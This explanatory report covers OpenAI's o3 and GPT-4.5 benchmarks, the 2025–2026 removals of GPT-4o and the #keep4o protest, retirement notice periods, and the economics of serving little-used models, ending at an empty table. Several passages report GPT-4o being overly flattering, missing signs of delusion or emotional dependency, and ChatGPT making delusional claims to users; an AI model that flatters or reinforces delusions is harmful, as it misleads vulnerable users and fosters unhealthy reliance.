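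The two ARC-AGI scores for o3 are higher than the ones ARC Prize published in April 2025, possibly because they come from a higher thinking setting. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that can use tools score higher than the table suggests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

FrontierMath scores are harder to compare over time because Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This means o3's 10% came from a flawed test. The best score in 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the new version.

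### Fewer major errors, more false statements

OpenAI had outside experts compare o3 with o1 on difficult, real-world tasks. They found that o3 was especially strong in programming, business consulting and coming up with creative ideas, and that it made 20 percent fewer major errors than o1. If o1 had made major errors in 30 tasks out of 100, for example, o3 would have made them in 24. Users still had to check o3's work.

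o3 made things up more often than o1 on questions about people. The system card gives results for PersonQA and SimpleQA, the two factual tests that OpenAI had also used for GPT-4.5. The last column shows the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4.5 at its launch.

| Test | Measure | o3 | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 59% | 47% | 78% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 33% | 16% | 19% |
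| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 49% | 47% | 62.5% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 51% | 44% | 37.1% |

(o1's PersonQA figures differ from those in the GPT-4.5 system card, probably because OpenAI tested a newer version of o1.)

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. The PersonQA figures partly support this. If both measures are shares of all the questions, o1 answered about 63 in every 100 and o3 about 92. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were correct and 17 were false.

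But a larger share of o3's answers were also false, about 36% compared with 25% for o1. o3's greater willingness to answer could explain the whole difference only if the extra questions were much harder, which is plausible since o1 had declined them. OpenAI said more research was needed to understand the cause.

Willison (2025) found the increase interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had shared few details of PersonQA. That is a fair reason to be cautious about how far the result applies, but GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on every row of the table, so someone who wanted facts from a model's memory had good reason to prefer GPT-4.5.

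### Why some users chose o3 for research

o3's advantage was in working through a question and gathering evidence. OpenAI's early testers praised its rigour as a partner for thinking through problems, and its ability to propose new hypotheses and evaluate them critically, particularly in biology, maths and engineering. Outside experts also found its answers more useful and easier to verify than those of earlier reasoning models, partly because it included web sources.

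OpenAI chose to publish these favourable reports, and they are little evidence of how many subscribers felt the same way. Vals AI's tests offer some independent support. o3 ranked first of 42 models on tax questions and second of 35 on corporate finance, but 15th of 55 on case law.

The way o3 worked probably mattered too. A user comparing several studies could have it search, read, calculate and search again within one request, usually in under a minute. With GPT-4.5, the user would have had to direct more of those steps.

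### o3-pro and the price cut

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, which uses the same underlying model as o3 but reasons for longer before answering. It replaced o1-pro for Pro and Team subscribers. OpenAI recommended it for hard questions where reliability was worth a wait of a few minutes. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category tested, including science, programming and writing.

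OpenAI also measured reliability by asking each question four times and counting it as solved only if all four answers were correct. A model with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt would get all four right only about 66% of the time.

The extra thinking helped on some tests but not others. In Epoch AI's listings, o3-pro beat o3 by 97% to 89% on a test of understanding long stories and by 85% to 81% on a coding test. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-pro scored 59%, slightly below o3's 61%. The two models have the same overall rating.

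In the same month OpenAI cut the API price of o3 by 80%, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The cut applied to the existing April snapshot, which OhMyGPT's *o3-2025-04-16* lists at $2.20 and $8.80, 10% above OpenAI's price. o3 now cost the same per token as GPT-4.1, though many of its answers still cost more because of its hidden thinking. The cost of the earlier request with 20,000 tokens of thinking fell from 94 cents to about 19 cents. The same request without thinking still cost 90 cents on GPT-4.5, which had a month left in the API.

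## The removals of GPT-4o, August 2025 to April 2026

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing eight older models from ChatGPT. These included GPT-4.5 and o3, whose first, short retirement came almost ten months before OpenAI announced the final one. Most of the protest was about GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 451 days as ChatGPT's default model for GPT-4o, more than for any other model since the original. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days and removed it permanently in February 2026.

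### One system instead of a menu

Before GPT-5, subscribers chose among models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. Altman called that menu a "very confusing mess" in a briefing for journalists (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many users never switched from the default model, so they stayed on a year-old one and missed what the newer ones could do.

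OpenAI designed GPT-5 to choose between models for users. In the system card, OpenAI described a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router with data on when users switched models manually, which answers they preferred and which were correct. When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over. Subscribers could still select GPT-5 Thinking.

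The release notes that Willison quoted listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.5, o4-mini, o4-mini-high, o3 and o3-pro for removal. Consumer accounts lost these models as soon as they received GPT-5. Old chats with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 opened in GPT-5, and those with o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking. The API did not change.

OpenAI had said that Pro, Team and Enterprise customers could still use the old models through a "legacy models" setting, according to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*. Free users and Plus subscribers had no such setting. Plus subscribers who liked GPT-4.5 could not turn to the API either, because OpenAI had shut the model off there 24 days earlier. In June, OpenAI had said it had no plans to remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

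### The protest and the reversal

Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost at once. One user had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-pro for deep research and GPT-4.5 for writing. This user objected to losing all of them overnight and cancelled a Plus subscription. MacRumors (2025) reported that others disliked GPT-5's short replies and how quickly they reached their usage limits.

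The router, which was faulty at launch, made things worse by sending some prompts to the wrong model. Users could not easily tell whether a poor answer came from a good model or a weaker one. Some suspected OpenAI of steering them to cheaper models to save money. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the router might be sending parts of one question to different models, which would explain contradictory answers, but he could not confirm it.

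Many of the complaints were personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cited a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A user mourning GPT-4.5 wrote that it had been "my only friend" and that its replacement answered with a single dry sentence. People were also attached to other companies' models. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

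OpenAI gave way in two steps. On 8 August, the day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. (Platformer dates the decision to Sunday 10 August, but Willison copied Altman's message within minutes of its appearance on the 8th.) This first fix restored only GPT-4o to Plus subscribers. On 12 August Altman announced a wider one, which gave the plans this access:

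| Plan | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | No |
| Plus ($20 a month) | In the menu by default | Through a setting | No |
| Team, Enterprise and Edu | In the menu by default | Through a setting | No |
| Pro ($200 a month) | In the menu by default | Through a setting | Yes |

Altman said OpenAI restricted GPT-4.5 because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the same problem that had shaped its launch and its removal from the API. According to OpenAI, Enterprise and Edu workspaces could later switch it on as a legacy model. o3 and GPT-4.5 remained available after August 2025, but paying users had to look for them. This was still true when OpenAI announced their retirement the following May.

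In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman also admitted that "suddenly deprecating old models" that people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that a product of this size had to give people "some level of predictability" about major changes, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. OpenAI already did this for its enterprise plan, and Turley said it would extend the practice. Neither man specified how many days' notice OpenAI would give.

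### Six more months of GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in the menu until February 2026, but people who selected it did not always get it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Turley confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. From 3 October, OpenAI sent such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked. The switching was probably a sensible precaution for users in distress, but it angered people who had paid to keep GPT-4o for these conversations.

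On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave final notice that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. On the same day in February, it also removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, whose removal it had announced earlier.

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing GPT-4o. The first was that it had built what people missed about GPT-4o into newer models. Users had said that they needed more time to move creative work to another model and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said this feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it had added settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm. The second reason was that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

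Fifteen days is not much notice. GPT-5 had a three-month legacy period before OpenAI removed it on the same date, and few people seem to have missed it. OpenAI also gave business customers more time than individuals, letting their custom GPTs keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. That extension makes sense for a company with tools to rebuild and test, but a novelist or a teacher on the Plus plan could have had similar work to do.

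OpenAI made no changes to the API on 13 February, and GPT-4o is due to remain there until January 2027. But OpenAI had repeatedly updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and developers could reach a recent version, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, only until OpenAI removed that name from the API on 17 February 2026. Wu notes that the most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and that OpenAI never published a snapshot of the later version. ChatGPT users who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o would therefore have found an older model than the one they had been using.

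### How many people 0.1% was

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Willison. If OpenAI's percentage referred to a user base of that size, the number choosing GPT-4o each day was

0.001 × 700,000,000 = 700,000 people.

This estimate is rough because the user count was more than five months old by the time of the notice and OpenAI did not specify what the 0.1% was a share of. If it meant people who used ChatGPT on a given day, the number would be smaller. It would be 350,000 if half of the weekly users were active each day. But a daily figure leaves out people who used GPT-4o only on other days, so the number who would miss it was probably higher than the number who chose it on any one day.

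The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because free users had not been able to select it since August. If, for example, 5% of all users had paid plans, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also made other models the default, and, as Willison noted about the old menu, most people use whatever model they are given. Low use of an older model is therefore weak evidence that people tried both and preferred the new one.

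This does not mean that OpenAI had to keep GPT-4o. Running a separate model for 0.1% of users takes computing power and staff time, and on the same assumption, 98% of paying users chose another model on a given day. But several hundred thousand people is a large group to move in two weeks, especially as OpenAI had known since August how strongly some of them felt.

### What the protesters wrote

Opponents of both removals posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Posting peaked in August 2025 and again, at a higher level, around the February retirement, by Wu's count. Two studies of these posts show what people wanted better than the most dramatic quotations do, but neither can show what GPT-4o users in general thought.

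In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first wave. The sample was all 1,482 English-language posts and replies with the hashtag that X's search tool returned for 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of dependence on the model, such as using it to automate tasks or treating it as a companion.

They found relational attachment in 402 posts, or 27%. The people who wrote these posts described GPT-4o as a friend, a partner or a source of comfort, and some had given it a name. One said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", meaning that the same chat with another model behind it was a different person. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, for example on a model that had become part of a creative business. Both themes appeared in 93 posts.

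The 27% figure depends on which posts one counts. Lai's appendix lists 489 posts, a third of the total, that treated the model as more than a tool, so the 27% must exclude some of these. Of all posts, 59% fitted none of the ten categories. By either count, therefore, most posts in the sample were not declarations of love or grief.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into a protest about rights, using a computer search for phrases about lost choice and for language about rights, consent or having a say. Of the 72 posts that explicitly mentioned a loss of choice, 31% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the rest. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of the language of grief and attachment.

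That fits the idea that people resent a change more when somebody imposes it on them. But the whole difference came from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced", about 16 of which also mentioned rights. The 41 milder posts about lost choice were no more likely than the others to mention rights. Lai calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right, because people who write that a company forced something on them may simply be people who also tend to write about rights.

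The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Restricting the study to English may also have affected the mood of the sample. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August and found that the Japanese ones were mostly about loss, while the English ones included more anger, jokes and commentary on the protest itself.

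Wu's August 2026 study is much larger and covers both removals. Wu collected 61,846 posts, excluding replies and reposts, that 6,270 accounts published in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a language model, sorted the posts according to written definitions. It labeled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify and 22,879 as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could have up to two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

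| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of GPT-4o's replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |
| Other | 2% |

Relationships were the most common theme by a small margin, and many posts combined them with other themes. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style, 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship, so it would be hard to separate protesters who valued it as a tool from those who saw it as a friend.

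Wu also analyzed the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand. In 46% of them, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or continued. In about 20%, they wanted more control over which model they used. People asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, in only 12% of the posts, and in fewer than 4% they wanted OpenAI to preserve the model long-term or let people run it independently. Longer notice would have addressed one real complaint but would not have satisfied most of these people.

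The percentages are less precise than they look. Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using 200 posts, one human reader and five language models. The human and the majority of the models agreed moderately well on the six main reasons. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody has yet checked the demand figures this way. The gap between 37% and 31% could plausibly shrink or disappear with a different classifier, but the gap between 46% and 4% probably would not.

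A more basic limit is that Wu's study looked at accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o, and people who use it want to keep GPT-4o. These accounts posted almost ten times each on average. If 700,000 people a day were choosing the model, the 6,270 accounts would equal less than 1% of that number, and nobody has surveyed the rest.

### Whether newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters described the newer models as cold. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman tried to measure this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six in which the user treated the AI as a companion. The ten user messages in each conversation stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies.

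An automated judge, itself a language model, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. These are the average scores on the three that matter most here:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: recognising and responding to feelings | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection: noticing signs of danger | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety: avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

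The empathy scores were almost identical. If the models were equally empathetic, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the test is not good evidence that they differed. The other two measures moved in opposite directions, and those changes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-4o's worst results came in a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. Its crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

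Keeman and Keeman go further than their evidence allows when they conclude that the protesters were wrong about what had changed. The scores are so close to the top of the scale that the judge may have been unable to tell a good reply from a better one. Users also complained about warmth, humour and familiarity, and a model can acknowledge someone's feelings correctly without having any of these.

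Another problem is that Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller models of its generation, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT users GPT-5.2 as the replacement for GPT-4o. They also used the API, where GPT-4o may not have been the version that ChatGPT users knew. They had no human ratings to compare with the automated ones, and the first author founded the company that makes the automated judge. They disclose this and plan to check the scores against those of clinical psychologists.

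Keeman and Keeman explain the protest by arguing that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally produced a strikingly sensitive reply that people remembered. However, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it had no comparable following. They attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a model for developers, but ChatGPT subscribers had been able to choose it since April 2025. The results on crisis detection are more useful than this theory because they bear on whether GPT-4o was safe for the people most attached to it.

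### Flattery, reliance and the case for choice

OpenAI was worried about GPT-4o before it first tried to remove the model. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later in August it said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, among other improvements. In October it added guidance that its models should not encourage users to isolate themselves or rely on the models emotionally.

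There was some evidence of harm by then. According to Platformer, a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Because people chose which chats to post, the analysis cannot show how common this was, and it covered more than two years of ChatGPT rather than GPT-4o alone.

People's wish to keep a model that flatters them is poor evidence that it is good for them. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher who made the related point that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Daring Fireball was harsher, finding GPT-4o's friendliness transparently phony and arguing that people who grieved for the model needed help that no chatbot could give.

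Many users found this attitude insulting. *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a paper from Heidelberg University, cites an interview on 8 August in which Altman suggested that some of them wanted a "yes man", and reports that users found such remarks condescending and paternalistic. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made demands objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake.

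The users' better argument is that adults can decide for themselves which legal product helps them, and that most users had shown no sign of harm. OpenAI partly accepted this, writing in its January notice of "treating adults like adults" and promising more choice within safeguards. Moving sensitive chats to another model was a compromise that dealt with the riskiest conversations without taking GPT-4o away from everyone. It was unpopular, and about a fifth of the posts that made demands opposed interventions of this kind.

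Concern about reliance is also a reason to give more notice. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, pointed out that suddenly losing a model could hurt someone who relies on it for advice about their life. Platformer proposed at least several months' notice, with an exception where a model risked catastrophic harm. Daring Fireball thought it unreasonable to expect old models to last forever but agreed that paying customers should get some warning.

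OpenAI did not treat GPT-4o as an emergency. It sold access to the model for six months after the first removal, left it in business customers' custom GPTs until April and kept a version in the API. It did not give safety as a reason in the January notice. Keeping the model available longer would have used computing power and might have prolonged some unhealthy attachments, but OpenAI published no explanation for giving individual subscribers only 15 days' notice.

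## The notice of May 2026 and the reason OpenAI gave

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT. The four-sentence announcement appeared on a release notes page, where the technology site TechRadar spotted it. GPT-4.5 was the only member of the GPT-4 family left in ChatGPT after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June*.

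### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI set these terms:

- GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT on 27 June, after a "sunset period" of 30 days.
- o3 would leave on 26 August, after 90 days.
- Until then, paying users could reach both models through their model settings.
- Nothing would change in the API.

OpenAI described the two as older models with "limited usage" and wrote that it was retiring such models "so we can better serve our newer, most capable models". It gave no other reason and no usage figures.

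OpenAI did not name a replacement for either model in the notice, although its March note on GPT-5.1 had listed a successor for each version it removed. It also did not mention o3-pro. It referred only to "paid users", although the previous August Altman had limited GPT-4.5 to the $200 plan for individual subscribers.

On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model most people were using, and promised more natural conversation and fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. Michelle Pokras, a research lead at OpenAI, wrote that the previous version had been "too bullet pilled", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. She added that the new version was also more factually accurate, better in languages other than English and less sycophantic.

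OpenAI also removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Canvas is a side panel for editing text or previewing code, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) explains. GPT-5.5 would instead put drafts and programs in special blocks inside its replies. Paying users could keep canvas by choosing a legacy model until OpenAI retired that model, which gave those who switched to GPT-4.5 one month.

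### Errors in the coverage

Some guides misdated the announcement to June. AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Dies June 27* (2026) gave the date as 3 June and counted 24 days until the removal. AI Tech Connect's *OpenAI Sets Firm Retirement Dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 in ChatGPT* (2026) also placed it in June. OpenAI's own figures put it on 28 May, which is both 30 days before 27 June and 90 days before 26 August. Android Authority wrote that GPT-4.5 would go "next month", so its article must date from May.

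AI Tool Briefing also treated GPT-4.5 as if it were still available in the API, where OpenAI had shut it down in July 2025. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI wrote that there were "no changes to the API" without distinguishing between the models. The Decoder and AI Tech Connect both got GPT-4.5's status right. Developers could keep using o3 through the API, but subscribers could not keep GPT-4.5 by paying for API access. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced o3's API shutdown as well.

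it-daily's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant and Retires GPT-4.5* (2026) reported that only Plus and Pro subscribers had access to the two models. In fact Enterprise and Edu workspaces could have them too.

it-daily also presented the retirements as a way to free computing capacity in OpenAI's data centres, and Thurrott similarly wrote that OpenAI wanted to free up resources. These explanations are guesses. They are sensible ones, but OpenAI did not mention data centres, chips or resources in the notice. Serving newer models better could also mean giving them more of its engineers' time.

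### How much notice users had

The periods in the May notice were longer than those OpenAI had given for its two most disputed removals:

| Announced | Model | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and five others | As each consumer account received GPT-5 | None |
| 29 January 2026 | GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
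| 28 May 2026 | o3 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

Other removals do not fit the table's trend toward longer notice. According to Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture*, OpenAI gave less than four weeks' notice in April 2025 that the original GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT. GPT-5 then had three months as a legacy model. In March 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-5 Thinking mini, a smaller model.

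OpenAI seems to have usually kept a main model available for three months after replacing it. Chowdhry's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model* reports that paying users could use GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026) reports the same period for GPT-5.2 Thinking, ending on 5 June. By this standard, the period for o3 was ordinary and the one for GPT-4.5 was short.

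OpenAI did not explain why it gave o3 users three times as much notice as GPT-4.5 users. It may have wanted to retire GPT-4.5 sooner because that model was unusually expensive to run. It may also have expected switching to be harder for people who had built research routines or custom GPTs around o3. The notice supports neither explanation.

Both periods were shorter than the notice OpenAI gave API developers, who had 91 days before losing GPT-4.5 in 2025 and have 183 days before losing o3.

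A notice period helps only those who know about it, and many ChatGPT users never read release notes. In August 2026 a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *In-product advance notice before model retirement*, that GPT-5.3 had disappeared from the menu within hours of their last session, with no countdown in the app and no message in existing chats. The user accepted that models have to be retired, but pointed out that OpenAI had warned people in advance about GPT-5.4. This is one person's experience of a different model, but a message inside the app seems an easy way to make 30 days' notice more useful.

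### Why a model with few users can be expensive

Even if hardly anybody used GPT-4.5 and o3, removing them could have freed more capacity than their low use would suggest, because the computing resources needed to run a model do not fall in proportion to its use.

A model can answer a request only when its weights are in the memory of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the calculations. Loading a large model takes time, so a company that wants to answer promptly keeps the weights loaded, and they take up memory even when nobody is using the model.

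To answer a request, the chips must read the model's weights from memory for each token they generate. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, by the figures in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025). A model that filled the memory could therefore generate at most about 41 tokens per second for one user, and the parts of the chip that do arithmetic would be idle most of the time.

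The solution is to serve many users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to calculate the next token in every waiting conversation. Engineers call such a group of conversations a batch. In the simplest case, with a small model on one chip and short conversations, Erdil's formula is:

chip time per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and (2 × N) ÷ C

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and b is the number of conversations in the batch. The chip can read B bytes and do C calculations per second. The expression with B gives the reading time, which the whole batch shares, and the expression with C gives the time for arithmetic, which each conversation needs separately.

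As the batch size b grows, the time spent reading weights per token falls until arithmetic becomes the limit. On an H100 with two-byte weights, this happens at about 300 conversations. Below that number, adding a user takes almost no extra time. A smaller batch makes each token more expensive and, in this simple case, doesn't make the answers faster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server costs $40 an hour and writes 20 tokens per second for each user. With one user, it writes 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $556.

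| Users at the same time | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,000 | $556 |
| 8 | 576,000 | $69 |
| 64 | 4.6 million | $8.70 |

The server costs the same in every row. With no users at all, the company would still pay $40 an hour.

The price is realistic for a server with eight fairly powerful chips. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) cites a rental price of $4.59 an hour for Nvidia's H200 in October 2026, or about $37 an hour for eight. It is less certain that every user still gets 20 tokens per second, because the chip also has to store and read data about each conversation, which takes more memory and time as the conversation gets longer. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token, so different conversations may need different parts and share less of the reading.

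Very large models need many chips for each copy. In Erdil's fuller calculation, an efficient installation of GPT-4 uses 100 H100s to serve 213 requests at once, at a cost of $4.53 per million tokens, though Erdil labels the GPT-4 figures speculative. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs only eight chips in the same calculation. At the $2 per chip per hour that Erdil assumes, the GPT-4 installation would cost $200 an hour, however few people used it. GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's earlier chat models, so keeping even one copy ready was probably expensive.

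### What Alibaba measured

The Chinese technology company Alibaba has published evidence that rarely used models waste chips in practice. Its cloud business sells access to hundreds of models, many of them rarely used. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 167.6 million requests to 779 of these models, which ran on about 30,000 GPUs.

| | Rarely used models | Popular models |
|---|---|---|
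| Share of models | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| Share of requests | 1.35% | 98.65% |
| Share of GPUs | 17.7% | 82.3% |

The rarely used models occupied about 5,300 GPUs, about 16 times as many per request as the popular models did.

One might expect a company to unload an unpopular model and load it again when somebody wants it. Xiang and colleagues show why this saves less than it seems to. If requests arrive at random, the share of time for which a model has at least one request in progress is

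1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the average number of requests per second and T is the average time in seconds that a request takes. In Alibaba's data, a typical rarely used model received one request every 27 seconds, and each took about 17 seconds. Such a model is therefore busy nearly half of the time, even though it could handle far more work while it is loaded.

The researchers then built Aegaeon, a system that lets several models share a GPU. It can pause one model partway through an answer, load another, and return to the first before the user notices much delay. In a trial with 47 models on Alibaba's cloud, it cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213. Average use of the GPUs' capacity rose from between 13% and 34% to 48%. The researchers saw no disruption over the 70 hours they monitored.

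The study supports OpenAI's reason by showing that little-used models can take up far more hardware than their share of requests would justify. But retirement is not the only remedy, since Alibaba saved 82% of the chips while keeping all 47 models.

It is doubtful whether OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-4.5. The largest models in Alibaba's trial had 72 billion weights, and the researchers reported switching times of under a second for models with 7 to 13 billion. GPT-4.5 was probably much larger than any of these, and very large models take longer to move in and out of memory. The researchers, most of whom work for Alibaba, were also testing their own system. Still, OpenAI has not said whether it tried to share chips between its older models before deciding to remove them.

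### How well the reason fits GPT-4.5 and o3

Alibaba's unpopular models received about one request a second or fewer. A model with "limited usage" in ChatGPT could receive far more requests because ChatGPT is so large. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes the default model as serving hundreds of millions of people. In January OpenAI disclosed that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but it published no such figure for GPT-4.5 or o3.

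As a hypothetical example, if one of them had a tenth of GPT-4o's share in a service with 700 million users, 70,000 people would use it each day. If each asked ten questions and got 500-token answers, the model would generate 350 million tokens a day, or about 4,050 per second. At 20 tokens per second per user, about 200 answers would be in progress at any moment. This would fill three of the 64-user servers in the earlier example, so the problem of half-empty servers would largely disappear.

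As with GPT-4o, low use would also say little about whether people valued the models, because OpenAI had made them hard to reach.

Even on busy servers, GPT-4.5 could have been a poor use of scarce chips. In Erdil's formula, the time for reading and the time for arithmetic are both proportional to the number of weights, N, so a model with twice as many weights needs twice as much chip time per token. An hour of chip time probably produced far fewer answers with GPT-4.5 than with a smaller model. This matters most if OpenAI cannot get enough chips, as Altman's 2025 remarks about GPT-4.5 suggested. OpenAI had given a similar reason for removing GPT-4.5 from the API. Techzine reported that OpenAI told TechCrunch it wanted to prioritise future models.

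If this was the real problem, more users would have required more chips, so low usage did not make GPT-4.5 expensive. Low usage would only have meant that the retirement affected fewer people.

The case is weaker for o3. After the June 2025 price cut, it cost developers the same per token as GPT-4.1, so OpenAI probably did not find it especially expensive to run, apart from its long hidden reasoning. OpenAI also had to keep o3 loaded for API customers until December 2026. Removing it from ChatGPT could free the chips serving ChatGPT users, but not the minimum needed to keep offering it through the API. GPT-4.5 had no API customers left, so OpenAI could unload it completely after June. That would fit with GPT-4.5's shorter notice period, although OpenAI has not confirmed the connection.

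Besides computing power, an old model also needs staff to keep it working with ChatGPT's search, memory and file tools, monitor its safety and fix whatever breaks. For example, as long as OpenAI offered canvas through legacy models, it had to support both canvas and the blocks that replaced it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it wrote that removing models let it focus on improving those "most people use today". When it announced in April 2026 that it was removing a group of API models, it cited reliability and making it easier for developers to choose. These reasons could apply to o3 even if its removal from ChatGPT freed few chips, but OpenAI did not mention them in the May notice.

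## The two removals and the models that took over, June to August 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, a day before the date in most reports. It very probably removed o3 on 26 August, although its release notes don't record the removal. GPT-5.5 took over the old GPT-4.5 chats, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by the time it removed o3.

| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT |
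|---|---|
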